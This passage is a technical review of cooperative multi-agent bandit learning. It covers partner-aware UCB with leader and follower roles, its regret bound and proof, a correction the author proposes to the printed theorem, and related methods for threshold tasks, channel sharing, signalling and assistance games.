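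A partner's beliefs may include beliefs about the agent's own beliefs, and so on without end. No computer can model infinitely many levels, so the framework stops at a finite depth. A level-0 agent treats its partner as noise in the environment, much as partner-blind UCB does. A level-1 agent models a level-0 partner, and a level-2 agent models partners up to level 1. Each may fail to predict a partner that reasons more deeply than it does.

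*Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (2023) explains that, in nested reasoning, an agent that updates its beliefs at one level must also work out how its partner's beliefs change at the level below, and so on down to level 0. According to *Learning from Humans as an I-POMDP* (2012), computation grows exponentially with the depth of nesting, the number of future steps and the complexity of the state. By contrast, the partner-aware follower makes one random draw per round and compares one index per column. In the largest simulation by Bıyık and colleagues, with 30 actions for each agent, the follower compares 30 indices per round and the leader compares 900.

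The histogram takes little computation, partly because it ignores the order of the leader's choices. A follower with $W = 1$ would therefore be wrong in every round against a leader who strictly alternates between rows. The histogram also cannot represent a leader who reacts to the follower, or distinguish a leader who is exploring from one who has found the best row.

The follower sees every joint action, so if it also knew the leader's rule, it could calculate the leader's exploration bonuses exactly. Only the leader's averages would be hidden, and the follower could estimate them by doubling its own, since it sees half of the rewards. In the deadlock example, however, this would give estimated leader indices of 0.831 for (0,0) and 0.986 for (1,1), so the follower would wrongly predict row 1. The histogram does better here because the leader's choices reflect the rewards that the follower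 missed.

The partner-aware follower uses the leader's choices only to predict the leader's next choice, not to correct its own reward averages. A fuller model would do both, so if the leader persisted in row 0, the follower would infer that (0,0) is probably better than its own records suggest. The listeners in Losey and colleagues' work make this kind of inference about obstacles they cannot see.

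### How much to remember and how often to repeat

In simulations with the means from the running table, Bıyık and colleagues found that a follower with $W = 1$ had lower regret than followers with longer memories. They explain that a UCB leader bases each choice on its entire history. Its indices change only gradually, so its last choice is a good guide to its next one.

The follower predicts the leader's next choice by drawing at random from the leader's last $W$ choices, so its chance of being right is the share of those choices that match the current one. If the leader moves permanently to a new row, a follower with $W = 1$ makes one wrong prediction, while a follower with $W = 25$ makes 13 on average because the old row drops out of its memory only gradually. If the leader tries another row for a single round and returns, both followers make two wrong predictions on average. The follower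 with $W = 1$ makes them in consecutive rounds. The follower with $W = 25$ is wrong in the first round and then has a 1 in 25 chance of being wrong in each of the next 25 rounds.

A longer memory also doesn't help against a leader who chooses at random with fixed probabilities, because drawing from the last 25 choices is then no more accurate than copying the latest one. It improves predictions only if the leader is more likely to return to an earlier row than to repeat its latest one. Bıyık and colleagues still use $W = 25$ in most simulations, because people tend to base decisions on recent events and may be less steady than a UCB leader.

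The leader is easier to predict when it repeats its choices. With $L = 2$ and $W = 1$, the follower is certain to predict correctly in every second round, and the proof of logarithmic regret relies on this. Losey and colleagues similarly concluded that a speaker should act less randomly than an ideal team with full communication would, so that the listener can interpret it. However, a leader with a large $L$ may have to repeat a choice it would already have abandoned.

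Changing $L$ made no significant difference in the simulations, so Bıyık and colleagues use $L = 1$ elsewhere. This also means that a person in the leader's role does not have to repeat every choice.

### Other levels of observability and larger tables

Bıyık and colleagues then tested leaders that saw 60%, 80% or 100% of rewards and followers that saw 20%, 50% or 80%, again using the means from the running table. Regret grew sublinearly in every case, with 100 runs each.

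The follower can learn even when it sees few of the rewards because its task is easier than a naive agent's. The two best joint actions differ by 0.2 in expected reward, but the two columns differ by 0.4 in either row. Auer and colleagues' bound on the number of tries grows with the inverse square of the gap, so it is a quarter as large for telling the columns apart. Missed rewards still slow the follower down. If it sees only 20% of rewards, the gap of 0.4 shrinks to 0.08 in its records, which makes the bound 25 times as large as it would be if the follower saw every reward.

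Regret also stayed sublinear when each agent had two, three or four actions, although it was higher with more actions. Bıyık and colleagues made these tables difficult by giving each one as many local optima as an agent had actions. In a separate test with 30 actions per agent, they drew the means at random.

### A chain of leaders

With more than two agents, the followers can fail to coordinate with each other even if they all correctly predict the best-informed agent. Suppose three agents have two actions each, and two of them correctly predict the third. Those two still have four combinations of their own actions to choose from, and they can deadlock as a naive pair can.

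Bıyık and colleagues solve this by ranking the agents by observability. The top agent predicts nobody and assumes that everyone else will comply. Each of the other agents predicts the actions of those ranked above it and expects those below it to comply, so the last agent predicts everyone else and chooses only its own action. Each prediction removes one agent from the problem. With four agents and two actions each, the top agent compares 16 joint actions, the second 8, the third 4 and the last 2.

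Regret was again sublinear in experiments with two, three and four agents, each with two actions. The observabilities were evenly spaced, so in the four-agent team the agents saw 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of rewards. Regret was averaged over 100 runs with $L = 1$ and $W = 25$.

Prediction errors add up along the chain. If each prediction is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, the last of four agents predicts all three others correctly in only 73% of rounds. The chain avoids nested beliefs, but the agents must still explore every joint action and keep a record for each. *Robust Multi-Agent Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Rewards and Information Asymmetry* gives the number of joint actions as the product of each agent's number of actions, so twenty agents with two actions each would have more than a million joint actions to learn about.

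## What the logarithmic regret guarantee covers

In Bıyık and colleagues' simulations, partner-aware UCB had sublinear regret in every setting with a UCB leader. Their guarantee of logarithmic regret applies only to a follower that remembers just the leader's last choice ($W = 1$) and a leader that plays each choice twice ($L = 2$). The printed bound contains an error. Regret can grow linearly if the agent with poorer sight leads.

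### The theorem

The bound depends on two kinds of gap in mean reward. Let $j^*(i)$ be the best column in row $i$. The first gap, $\tilde\Delta_{(i,j)}$, is between that column and column $j$ of the same row. The second, $\Delta_{(i,j^*(i))}$, is between the best joint action overall and the best one in row $i$. In the running table, where (0,0), (1,1), (0,1) and (1,0) have means of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the two columns differ by 0.4 in each row, and the best joint action in row 1 is 0.2 below the best overall.

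Suppose both agents know the number of rounds $T$ in advance and set $\delta = 1/T^2$. According to the theorem, the team's regret is then at most

$$(p_{\max}+p_{\min})\,\Delta_{\max}\left[\sum_{i\neq a_*^{(L)}}\frac{16\log T}{p_{\max}^2\,\Delta_{(i,j^*(i))}^2}+\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq j^*(i)}\frac{16\log T}{p_{\max}^2\,\tilde\Delta_{(i,j)}^2}+\frac{3|\mathcal A_L||\mathcal A_F|}{2}\right].$$

Here $p_{\max}$ is the leader's observability, $p_{\min}$ is the follower's, and $a_*^{(L)}$ is the best row. The first sum comes from the leader ruling out inferior rows, and the second from the follower ruling out inferior columns within each row. The last term grows with the number of joint actions but not with $T$. It allows for rounding and for the small chance that an agent's records are badly misleading.

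The factor in front converts the number of mistakes into regret by counting each one as if the team had played the worst joint action, which falls short of the best by $\Delta_{\max}$.

### How the proof works

With $W = 1$ and $L = 2$, the follower correctly predicts the row at least every second round, and then only has to find the best column in that row.

In the proof, the bonus after $n$ tries is $\sqrt{4\log T/n}$. Consider a column whose mean is lower than that of the best column in its row by $\tilde\Delta$. A follower with observability $p$ sees a gap of only $p\tilde\Delta$. After

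$$u = \frac{16\log T}{p^2\tilde\Delta^2}$$

tries, the bonus has shrunk to half of this observed gap. The column's index can then exceed the best column's observed mean only if its average is too high by at least the other half, which has a probability of at most $1/T^2$. The best column's own index almost certainly stays above its observed mean, so the follower stops choosing the inferior column.

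Once the follower has settled on the best column in each row, the leader's choice is simpler too. Row 1 now leads to (1,1) and row 0 leads to (0,0), and the leader has to try (1,1) enough times to see that it is worse. The same formula gives the number of tries, using the leader's observability and the gap between those two joint actions.

Finally, the proof adds up the tries for all inferior joint actions and doubles the total, because it has counted only every second round. For any one joint action, the probability that an agent's records are misleading is roughly $1/T$. Even if the team then played badly in all $T$ rounds, this would add only about one expected mistake per joint action.

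The doubling doesn't count one kind of mistake. When the leader returns from row 1 to row 0, the follower still expects row 1, so the team plays (0,1) for one round. This can happen at most once for every two rounds spent in row 1, so the number of these mistakes also grows only logarithmically.

### How well the follower sees

The printed theorem has $p_{\max}$ in both sums, but the proof uses $p_{\min}$ for the follower's task. The proof is right on this point, because the follower has to tell the columns apart using its own records. The AAAI 2022 version contains the same error.

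For the running table, with a leader that sees every reward and a follower that sees half, the bracket contains these multiples of $\log T$:

| Joint action to rule out | Agent that rules it out | As printed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | Leader | 400 | 400 |
| (0,1) | Follower | 100 | 400 |
| (1,0) | Follower | 100 | 400 |
| Total | | 600 | 1,200 |

The leading factor is $1.5 \times 0.6 = 0.9$, so the printed bound is about $540\log T$ and the corrected one is about $1{,}080\log T$. The corrected bound is large enough to cover the extra plays of (0,1), because each adds only 0.3 to regret and the bound allows 0.45 per mistake.

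The printed bound fails in the extreme case where the follower never sees a reward. Every average the follower records is then zero, so its indices depend only on how often the team has tried each joint action, and it keeps switching between columns. Even if the leader stays in row 0, the team plays (0,1) about half the time and regret grows linearly. The printed bound would still be logarithmic, at about $360\log T$. With $p_{\min}$ in the second sum, the bound becomes infinite, which is consistent with linear regret.

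The correction matters more when the follower sees a smaller share of the rewards. At 20%, the printed bound is about $432\log T$ and the corrected bound is about $3{,}888\log T$.

### How many rounds it takes

A logarithmic bound can be too large to be useful in a short run. In the running table, a team that played the worst joint action in every round would have a regret of $0.45T$. The printed bound falls below $0.45T$ only after about 11,200 rounds, and the corrected bound after about 24,200.

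After 1,000 rounds, the largest possible regret is 450, but the corrected bound is about 7,466. The proof allows the follower about 2,760 tries to rule out a single column, more than the whole run contains. The guarantee therefore places no useful limit on regret in the trials with people, none of which had runs longer than 1,000 rounds.

The team could also do much better than the worst case and still fail to find the best joint action. If it played (1,1) in every round, its regret would be $0.15T$, which exceeds the corrected bound only after about 81,000 rounds.

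This is partly because the agents keep different records. Chang and colleagues prove a bound for players who share every reward and follow a common index. For the running table, that bound is about $107\log T$ lost rewards. The corrected bound for the partner-aware team is about $1{,}440\log T$ in the same unit, after dividing by the team's average observability of 0.75. The team may lose less than this, because the bound is loose. It counts every mistake at the largest possible loss, although many mistakes are plays of (1,1), which loses only 0.2.

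A method with a slower-growing regret bound can also do worse in practice. *Robust Multi-Agent Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Rewards and Information Asymmetry* includes a method for players who can't see each other's actions. They explore on a fixed schedule and otherwise play what looks best to them. Their regret bound grows with the square of the logarithm of the number of rounds, but their regret over a million rounds was about 292. The procedure described earlier, in which players signal which joint actions to eliminate, has a logarithmic bound, but its regret reached about 4,115.

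### Repeating choices and exploring less

The theorem does not cover the settings used in most of the simulations or in the trials with people. Bıyık and colleagues say that the proof can be generalised to any $W$ and $L$ with

$$\lfloor W/2+1\rfloor < L.$$

This condition ensures that, by the last repetition of a choice, more than half of the follower's memory consists of the leader's current row. It requires the leader to have $L$ of at least 2 when the follower has $W = 1$, and at least 14 when the follower has $W = 25$. The leader in most simulations and in the trials had $L = 1$, which never satisfies the condition.

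For $W = 1$, the leader's own rule already achieves much of what the repetition is meant to achieve. Suppose the leader aims for (0,0), but the follower expects row 1 and the team plays (0,1). Only the index of (0,1) changes, and (0,1) is also in row 0. The highest index is therefore still in row 0, so the leader plays that row again, and this time the follower predicts it correctly. The follower can be wrong twice in a row only if its first mistake happens to produce the joint action the leader wanted. This may explain why changing $L$ made no significant difference in the simulations, but it does not prove the regret guarantee for $L = 1$.

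The agents also explored much less than the proof assumes, with $c = 0.025$ in most simulations and 0.01 in the trials instead of 2. The smaller bonuses make it much more likely that an agent underestimates the best joint action. For rewards of 0 or 1, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality shows that the probability of an average falling short of its mean by more than the bonus is at most $T^{-4c}$. The proof needs this probability to be no more than $1/T^2$. With $c = 2$ the bound is $T^{-8}$, which is negligible, but with $c = 0.025$ it is $T^{-0.1}$, or about 50% for 1,000 rounds and 25% for a million.

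Less exploration can still work better in a typical run. In simulations of 100,000 rounds, *Optimal Cooperative Multiplayer Learning Bandits with Noisy Rewards and No Communication* tested the elimination procedure with margins about a third as wide as the standard UCB bonus. Players using this procedure had lower regret than UCB players who shared their rewards. The paper's explanation is that narrower margins eliminate inferior joint actions faster, though margins that are too narrow can also eliminate good ones.

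### When the agent with poorer sight leads

Bıyık and colleagues suggest assigning the roles at random when nobody knows which agent sees rewards more reliably, and replacing $p_{\max}$ with $p_{\min}$ in the bound. Regret would then remain logarithmic even if the leader were the less reliable agent. The following calculation, which is not in their paper, suggests that for some reward tables regret would not remain logarithmic in that case.

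The problem is in the proof's second lemma, which bounds how often the leader chooses inferior rows. The lemma assumes that the team tries every joint action in such a row $u$ times, which would make the leader's indices accurate. But the follower chooses the column and may stop trying a poor one much earlier.

This does no harm in the running table when the roles are in their intended order. A follower that sees half of the rewards observes averages of about 0.1 for (1,0) and 0.3 for (1,1). It stops trying (1,0) when the bonus falls to 0.2, after about $100\log T$ tries instead of the $400\log T$ assumed in the proof. The leader's index for (1,0) is then $0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4$, well below the 0.8 it observes for (0,0), so it has no reason to choose row 1.

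Now suppose the leader sees half of the rewards and the follower sees them all. Ignoring noise, the follower stops trying the worse column in each row when its bonus falls to 0.4. The leader has the same bonuses, since both agents count the same plays, but it observes lower averages:

| Joint action | True mean | Leader's average | Bonus when the follower stops | Leader's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
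| (0,1) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| (1,0) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The leader's index for (0,0), the best joint action, approaches only 0.4 as the team keeps playing it, so the leader ranks both inferior joint actions above it. The team still does well in this table, but by luck. The leader aims for (0,1) and plays row 0, and the follower responds with column 0, so the team plays (0,0).

This luck disappears if (0,1) has a mean of 0.7 instead of 0.4. The two columns in row 0 then differ by only 0.1, so the follower keeps trying (0,1) until its bonus falls to 0.1. The leader's index for (0,1) drops to $0.35 + 0.1 = 0.45$, which is below the 0.5 for (1,0), so the leader aims for (1,0) and plays row 1. The follower knows that (1,1) is better and responds with column 1. The leader's index for (1,0) does not change, so the leader keeps playing row 1 and the team stays at (1,1).

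The follower's prediction errors offer an unreliable way out. When the leader moves from row 0 to row 1, the follower still expects row 0 and plays column 0, so the team tries (1,0) once more. This usually lowers the leader's index for (1,0), and the leader returns to row 0. But there is a 10% chance that the try succeeds and the leader sees it, in which case the index rises and the leader stays in row 1. In a run of ten million rounds with the proof's constants, it would take about 78 unsuccessful tries to lower the index from 0.5 to 0.45, so the team is almost certain to get stuck at (1,1) first.

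Its regret would then grow by 0.15 per round, to roughly 1.5 million over the run. The bound that Bıyık and colleagues propose for randomly assigned roles is about 122,000 for this table.

More generally, write $p_L$ for the leader's observability and $p_F$ for the follower's. If $p_F$ is larger, the leader's highest index in row $i$ approaches

$$p_L\,\mu_{(i,j^*(i))} + (p_F-p_L)\max_j\tilde\Delta_{(i,j)}.$$

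The first term is the average the leader should use to compare rows. The second is an error that favours rows whose columns differ widely. In the changed table, the error outweighs the true difference between the rows if the leader sees less than 60% as many rewards as the follower. If the leader sees at least as many, the error disappears, because the follower keeps trying the poor columns long enough to correct the leader's indices.

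Having the better-informed agent lead therefore helps keep the team from getting stuck, as well as speeding up learning. With random roles, each agent has a 50% chance of leading. In the changed table, the team would then get stuck in nearly half of all long runs, so its expected regret would grow linearly.

### Later proofs for other procedures

There appears to be no published correction of the theorem or extension to $L = 1$. *Optimal Cooperative Multiplayer Learning Bandits with Noisy Rewards and No Communication* and *Robust Multi-Agent Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Rewards and Information Asymmetry* prove logarithmic regret for players with separate reward records, but only for the elimination procedure.

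That procedure avoids the problem with the second lemma. *Robust Multi-Agent Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Rewards and Information Asymmetry* proves that whenever a joint action's turn comes, the players have tried every other remaining joint action at least as often. A player can stop the team from trying a joint action only by removing it from everyone's list, so a leader can't keep aiming for one that its partner has abandoned.

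Both papers assume that every player's rewards have the same mean, which is not true when the agents miss different shares of the rewards. The argument should still hold, because missed rewards do not change how the arms rank by an agent's average reward. An agent that misses more rewards would need longer to rule out an arm, but it could rely on its partner's signals.

For the original running table, this would give a bound of about $440\log T$ if one agent sees every reward and the bonuses are those in the proof by Bıyık and colleagues. That bound is less than half the corrected one for partner-aware UCB. Both agents would have to know the signals, but not which of them sees better.

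## Which reward and information structures make prediction worthwhile

Predicting the leader's row helps the follower only if the follower's best column depends on that row and the follower is unsure which row the leader will choose. If the follower sees the leader move first, or can calculate what the leader will do, it has nothing to predict.

### Rewards that add up

The four means of the running table, arranged differently, make a task in which prediction adds very little:

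| | Running table, column 0 | Running table, column 1 | Additive table, column 0 | Additive table, column 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Row 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

In the additive table, each mean is the sum of a row effect and a column effect. Row 0 is better by 0.4 in both columns, and column 0 is better by 0.2 in both rows. The kitchen would have such a table if customers liked the patty at the bottom and liked tomato next, but did not care about the combination. In the running table, by contrast, which column is better depends on the row.

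If the leader plays row 0 in a fraction $q$ of rounds, column 0 of the additive table appears to give a partner-blind follower an average reward of $0.4 + 0.4q$, and column 1 appears to give $0.2 + 0.4q$. Column 0 is therefore better by 0.2 whatever the leader does. The follower's averages can still go out of date. If it tried column 0 only while the leader was in row 1, and column 1 only after the leader had moved to row 0, column 1 looks better by 0.6 to 0.4. But each new try of column 0 now gives 0.8 on average, so further exploration corrects the mistake.

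A partner-aware follower also finds column 0, and after that its wrong predictions don't reduce its reward. But it learns more slowly than a partner-blind follower because it keeps a separate record for each row. With 30 actions per agent, it has to estimate 900 averages instead of 30.

Naive UCB is riskier here than ignoring the partner. Suppose the team has tried (1,1), which is now the worst joint action, three times, and the follower has seen one success. With the same horizon and exploration constant as in the earlier deadlock example, the follower's index for (1,1) is 0.67. If this is the follower's highest index and the leader aims for (0,0), the team deadlocks at (0,1) and loses 0.2 per round.

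A partner-blind follower can cope if the same column is best in every row, even when the table is not additive. With independent random means, this happens in half of two-by-two tables, one in nine three-by-three tables and one in 64 four-by-four tables. In a two-by-two table, the follower can also manage without prediction if one row is best for the leader in both columns, because the leader will settle on that row and the follower can adapt. The only two-by-two tables with neither feature are those with a second local optimum.

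### Other ways to misrecord a reward

Bıyık and colleagues also checked whether the advantage of partner-aware UCB depends on agents missing successes. In a "flipped" setting, an agent sometimes records a success whatever the customer thought. If it does so with probability $f$, a joint action with mean $\mu$ appears to pay $f + (1-f)\mu$. With $f = 0.5$, the means in the running table appear as 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The order survives and the gaps are half as large, just as they are for an agent that misses half of the successes. (The paper's usual setting of $p_1 = 1$ would make agent 1 record a success in every round here, so the simulation presumably used another value.)

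In the other setting, rewards follow a Gaussian distribution, and each agent sees the team's reward plus its own random noise. The noise has a standard deviation parameter of 0.1 for the leader and 0.5 for the follower. Averaged over 100 runs with random means, partner-aware UCB had sublinear regret in both settings and did better than naive UCB.

Gaussian noise does not shift an agent's averages, so both agents approach the same means. A leader with noisier observations should therefore avoid the problem described earlier, in which a leader that misses more rewards than the follower systematically overrates some rows. Neither simulation changes how the reward depends on the two choices, so they extend the result to other kinds of noise but not to other kinds of task.

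### Tasks that need several agents at once

Some tasks give no reward unless enough agents choose them together. Ledford and Regli (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate Under Threshold Rewards*, simulated three agents that each chose one of five tasks per round. The agents did not know how many agents each task needed, and those that completed a task shared its reward equally.

| Task | Agents needed | Chance of success | Reward | Average team reward |
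|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 6 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.6 | 20 | 12 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.4 | 12 | 4.8 |
| 4 (decoy) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The team earns the most, 12 per round, when all three agents choose task 2. Independent UCB agents, which learn only about their own choices, did best on the tasks that need one agent. If one of them does task 0 and the other two share task 1, the team earns 6.7 per round. Over the simulation's 10,000 rounds, the team would earn 53,000 less than if all three agents always chose task 2.

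Independent exploration is very unlikely to reveal task 2. If each agent tries it in 5% of rounds, all three try it together in an average of one round out of 8,000, and each agent's average reward for task 2 is about 0.01 per try.

The division of rewards makes the problem worse by giving an independent learner a reason to leave task 2, even if all three agents start there. Each agent's share of task 2 is 4 on average, but an agent alone on task 1 earns 4.2. If one agent leaves, the team's reward falls from 12 to 4.2. The kitchen has no such conflict because both agents want the same customers to be satisfied.

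Prediction alone would not lead the team to task 2 either. An agent that correctly predicts that the others will be elsewhere will stay away too. One agent has to go first, as the top agent does in the chain of leaders that Bıyık and colleagues propose for larger teams. That agent would choose task 2 as its part of the best joint action, and the others would predict this and join it. The agents would need to see each other's choices, value the team's whole reward and learn the rewards of 125 joint actions. There appears to be no published test of this.

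Ledford and Regli let the agents exchange all their observations in every round without penalty. Their method, T-Coop-UCB, initially estimates that every task needs the whole team. It lowers this estimate when a smaller group succeeds and raises it after a run of failures. Averaged over 30 runs, the team's reward came close to that of an oracle with full information about the tasks. Agents that share their records and a rule for dividing up the work do not need to predict each other, so this result provides little evidence about the value of prediction.

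Two of the comparisons are hard to interpret. A cooperative version of UCB that knew how many agents each task needs did worse than T-Coop-UCB. Ledford and Regli say this was because it could not tell bad luck from too few agents, but a team with that knowledge should be able to. They also describe the regret of all the learning methods as sublinear, but the other methods' average rewards remained lower, and a team that stays below 12 per round has linear regret.

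### Options with room for only a few

Hu and Pacchiano (2025), in *Meet Me at the Arm*, study the opposite difficulty. Players such as wireless devices choose among channels, each with an unknown capacity. If more players choose a channel than it can hold, they all receive nothing. Otherwise each receives its own random reward. A player can't see the others' choices or why it received a zero.

Two players share two channels that each have room for one player and give average rewards of 0.8 and 0.6. Together the players can earn an average of 1.4 per round by using different channels. If both run UCB over their own choices, with identical records and the same rule for ties, they choose the same channel and both record a zero. Their records remain identical, so they collide in every later round and lose an average of 1.4 each time.

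A player that could see the other's past choices could predict which channel would be free, so the task is well suited to a leader and a follower. But when those choices are hidden, the player can't build a histogram of them.

Hu and Pacchiano simulated four players choosing among five channels, each with room for two players, across 100 runs. In runs longer than about 400,000 rounds, independent UCB had much higher average regret than their method, A-CAPELLA, and its regret varied far more. They attribute this to players with identical records repeatedly colliding.

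A-CAPELLA has logarithmic regret, but it depends on an agreed protocol. One player, the coordinator, deliberately overcrowds a good channel, and the others treat the resulting run of zeros as a signal. Each player must know the number of players and their own assigned number. The simulation compared A-CAPELLA with EXP3, a bandit method built for rewards that an adversary may choose. A-CAPELLA had lower regret only in runs longer than 600,000 rounds, so signalling may add more regret than it prevents in shorter runs.

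### When both agents see the same rewards

Players who learn only about their own choices get stuck when they have identical records, but naive UCB agents benefit from them. Bıyık and colleagues note that two naive UCB agents that see every reward learn like a single agent, with logarithmic regret, so neither needs to model the other.

Chang and colleagues prove that the agents do not even have to see each other's actions. Their method, mUCB, begins with a fixed schedule. In a two-by-two table, agent 1 plays rows 0, 0, 1, 1 while agent 2 plays columns 0, 1, 0, 1, so both know which joint action produced each of the first four rewards. From then on they compute the same indices and break ties by the same rule, which lets each agent work out what the other is playing. If the rewards are independent from round to round, regret is at most

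$$3\sum_a \Delta_a + \sum_{a:\Delta_a>0}\frac{(6+4\sqrt2)\log T}{\Delta_a}.$$

Expecting compliance is correct here because each agent knows that the other is making the same calculation.

The argument requires the agents' records to be identical, but not complete. If the person in the kitchen ignored the customers' faces and relied on a display of what the robot's sensor detects, both agents would miss the same half of the successes. This halves every gap, which makes the bound on lost rewards four times as large, or about $428\log T$ for the running table. The corrected bound for partner-aware UCB is about $1{,}440\log T$, even though its leader sees every reward. These are upper limits, so the actual losses could rank differently, but the comparison suggests that sharing a record can help the team more than having one agent see every reward.

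The agents must also use the same exploration constant. Suppose both have the leader's records from the earlier deadlock example, in which the leader's indices were 0.93 for (0,0) and 0.79 for (1,1). If the follower uses the proof's constant of 2 instead of 0.025, its indices are 1.98 and 2.26. The leader then aims for (0,0) and the follower for (1,1), so they deadlock at (0,1) despite having identical records.

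### Signalling through deviations

When rewards are private, naive UCB can have linear regret, but the elimination procedure described earlier keeps regret logarithmic without any prediction. In this procedure, which *Optimal Cooperative Multiplayer Learning Bandits with Noisy Rewards and No Communication* calls mUCB-Intervals, each player computes an interval around its average for every joint action,

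$$\hat\mu_a \pm \gamma\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n_a}},$$

where $\gamma$ sets the width. A player considers a joint action inferior once its whole interval lies below the interval of another.

The paper illustrates this with two players whose actions are numbered 1 and 2. They agree on the order (1,1), (1,2), (2,1), (2,2) and try each joint action once. In round 5, (1,1) is due again, but player 1's interval for it now lies entirely below its interval for (2,1), so player 1 plays action 2 instead of action 1. Player 2 has no reason to deviate and plays action 1, so the team plays (2,1). Player 2 sees the deviation and deletes (1,1) from its list. Both players now have the same three joint actions left, and (1,2) is due in round 6.

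In practice, a player needs far more than one try of each joint action. The following counts use the running table and a horizon of 1,000 rounds, and assume that every average equals its expected value. With bonuses as wide as in the proof by Bıyık and colleagues, a player who sees all rewards needs 308 tries of each of the four joint actions to separate the best from the worst, so the run would end before the first signal. With an exploration constant of 0.025, the three inferior joint actions drop out after 4, 9 and 35 tries and the team finishes in about 83 rounds, but it is more likely to delete the best joint action.

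A person may not follow this procedure even after learning it, because they would have to remember which burger was due and keep making burgers they already disliked until the intervals separated. If they play row 1 by mistake when (0,0) is due, the robot deletes the best burger, and the procedure cannot restore it. In the 83-round example, (0,0) is due 35 times, so if the person slips in 1% of rounds, there is a 30% chance that the robot deletes it.

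In *Multiplayer Information Asymmetric Bandits in Metric Spaces*, Chang and Karthik (2025) extend these methods to continuous choices, such as how much sauce to add. They assume that similar amounts lead to similar rewards and divide each player's range into a grid. The players then run mUCB on the grid if they share rewards and mUCB-Intervals if they don't. A finer grid is less likely to miss the best amounts but contains more joint actions to learn about. For two players who each choose one quantity, the regret bound grows roughly as $T^{5/6}$.

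Elimination does not work in the contextual problem that Chang and Lu study, because a joint action that is inferior in one round may be the best in the next. As described earlier, if the features are random, the players' estimates become more alike, and they can rely on this instead. If the players also cannot see each other's actions, they first play an agreed joint action for $\sqrt T$ rounds and then act on what they have learned without updating it. Their regret bound still grows roughly as $\sqrt T$, but with a factor of $K^{2m}$ for $m$ players with $K$ actions each, which is 16 for two players with two actions and 65,536 for four players with four.

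### When the partner moves second

The kitchen problem is much simpler if the robot waits to see whether the person puts down the patty or the cheese. Kao, Wei and Subramanian (2021) analyse teams of this kind in *Decentralized Cooperative Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Information Structure*. The leader chooses one of $A$ rows, and the follower sees that row before choosing one of $B$ columns. Both see the reward, but the leader never sees the column.

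The follower faces a separate, ordinary bandit problem in each row. The leader has a harder task, because a low average may mean that a row is poor or that the follower has not yet found the right column. It can still treat the follower as part of the environment if it widens its bonus. In each round it picks the row $a$ with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu(a) + \sqrt{\frac{\kappa B\log(T/\delta)}{n(a)}} + c\sqrt{\frac{\log(T/\delta)}{n(a)}},$$

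where $n(a)$ is the number of times it has tried the row, $\delta$ is a small allowed probability of failure and $c$ is a constant. The last term is the usual bonus for random variation. The middle term comes from the follower's own regret bound. Kao and colleagues assume that in $n$ tries of a row, the follower loses at most $\sqrt{\kappa B n\log(T/\delta)}$ compared with always choosing the best column, where a smaller $\kappa$ means a better learner. Dividing this loss by $n$ gives the middle term.

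Suppose the follower in the running table has played column 0 in four of its ten tries of row 0 and column 1 in the other six. Row 0 then has an expected average of 0.56. If the follower has already found column 1 in row 1, that row averages about 0.6 and looks better to the leader. The follower's inexperience has lowered row 0's average by 0.24, and adding this back gives 0.8, the value of the row once the follower has learned. The leader does not know the size of this reduction, but the middle term is an upper limit on it, so the widened bonus keeps the leader from abandoning row 0 too early.

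This makes the leader explore more. With $\kappa = c = 1$ and two columns, the middle term makes the bonus 2.4 times as large, so the leader needs nearly six times as many tries to shrink it to the same size. With 30 columns, it needs about 42 times as many. The team's total regret is still of order $\sqrt{ABT\log(T/\delta)}$. Apart from logarithmic factors, no method can guarantee slower growth in $A$, $B$ and $T$, even if one agent controls both choices. Kao and colleagues also prove logarithmic regret for a table with fixed gaps.

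The follower can use any bandit method that learns well enough in each row, including UCB1. If it misses half the rewards, as the kitchen robot does, its losses per row can double, and $\kappa$ would have to be four times as large to allow for them.

Kao and colleagues extend the approach to tasks with $H$ steps and $S$ possible states, where each move also affects what happens next. Their regret bound grows as $\sqrt{H^7S^2ABT}$, where $T$ is now the number of times the team performs the task. The best known lower bound is $\sqrt{H^2SABT}$. For a task with ten steps and ten states, the two differ by a factor of 1,000, so it is unclear how much a team loses in longer tasks by learning in this decentralised way.

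### When only the person knows what is wanted

A follower that moves second may still not know what the leader wants. In an assistance game, a human and an assistant share a reward that depends on a preference only the human can see. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated version in which the preference can change every round. The human sees the preference and acts, then the assistant sees the action and responds. In the kitchen, the person might hear each customer's order while the robot sees only the first ingredient the person puts on the bun. The person has to choose an ingredient that suits the customer and also helps the robot infer the order.

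The human's policy assigns an action to each preference, and the assistant's policy assigns a response to each human action. With two preferences and two actions per agent, there are 16 pairs of policies, which a computer can easily compare. With ten preferences and four actions per agent, there are about 268 million.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues therefore compare the team's reward with $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. Their efficient algorithms keep regret against this lower standard to about $T^{3/4}$. In the long run, the team is guaranteed at least about 63% of the best pair's reward, but it may never earn the rest.

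The human's algorithm plans for both agents and plays its own half, much like a naive UCB agent. The assistant runs a separate learner for each human action to find which response currently gives the highest reward, without predicting the human or inferring the preference. It has to adapt every time the human changes the plan. If the plan changes $s$ times, the regret is about $\sqrt{Ts}$, so the human's algorithm changes the plan only about $\sqrt T$ times, which gives regret of about $T^{3/4}$. Partner-aware UCB similarly combines a leader whose choices change gradually with a follower that adapts quickly.

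Regret falls to about $\sqrt T$ if the human and the assistant agree on a code beforehand. The human then signals a new plan through a sequence of actions, and the assistant can adopt it immediately. Even without the code, the human would have to plan for both agents and change the plan only rarely.

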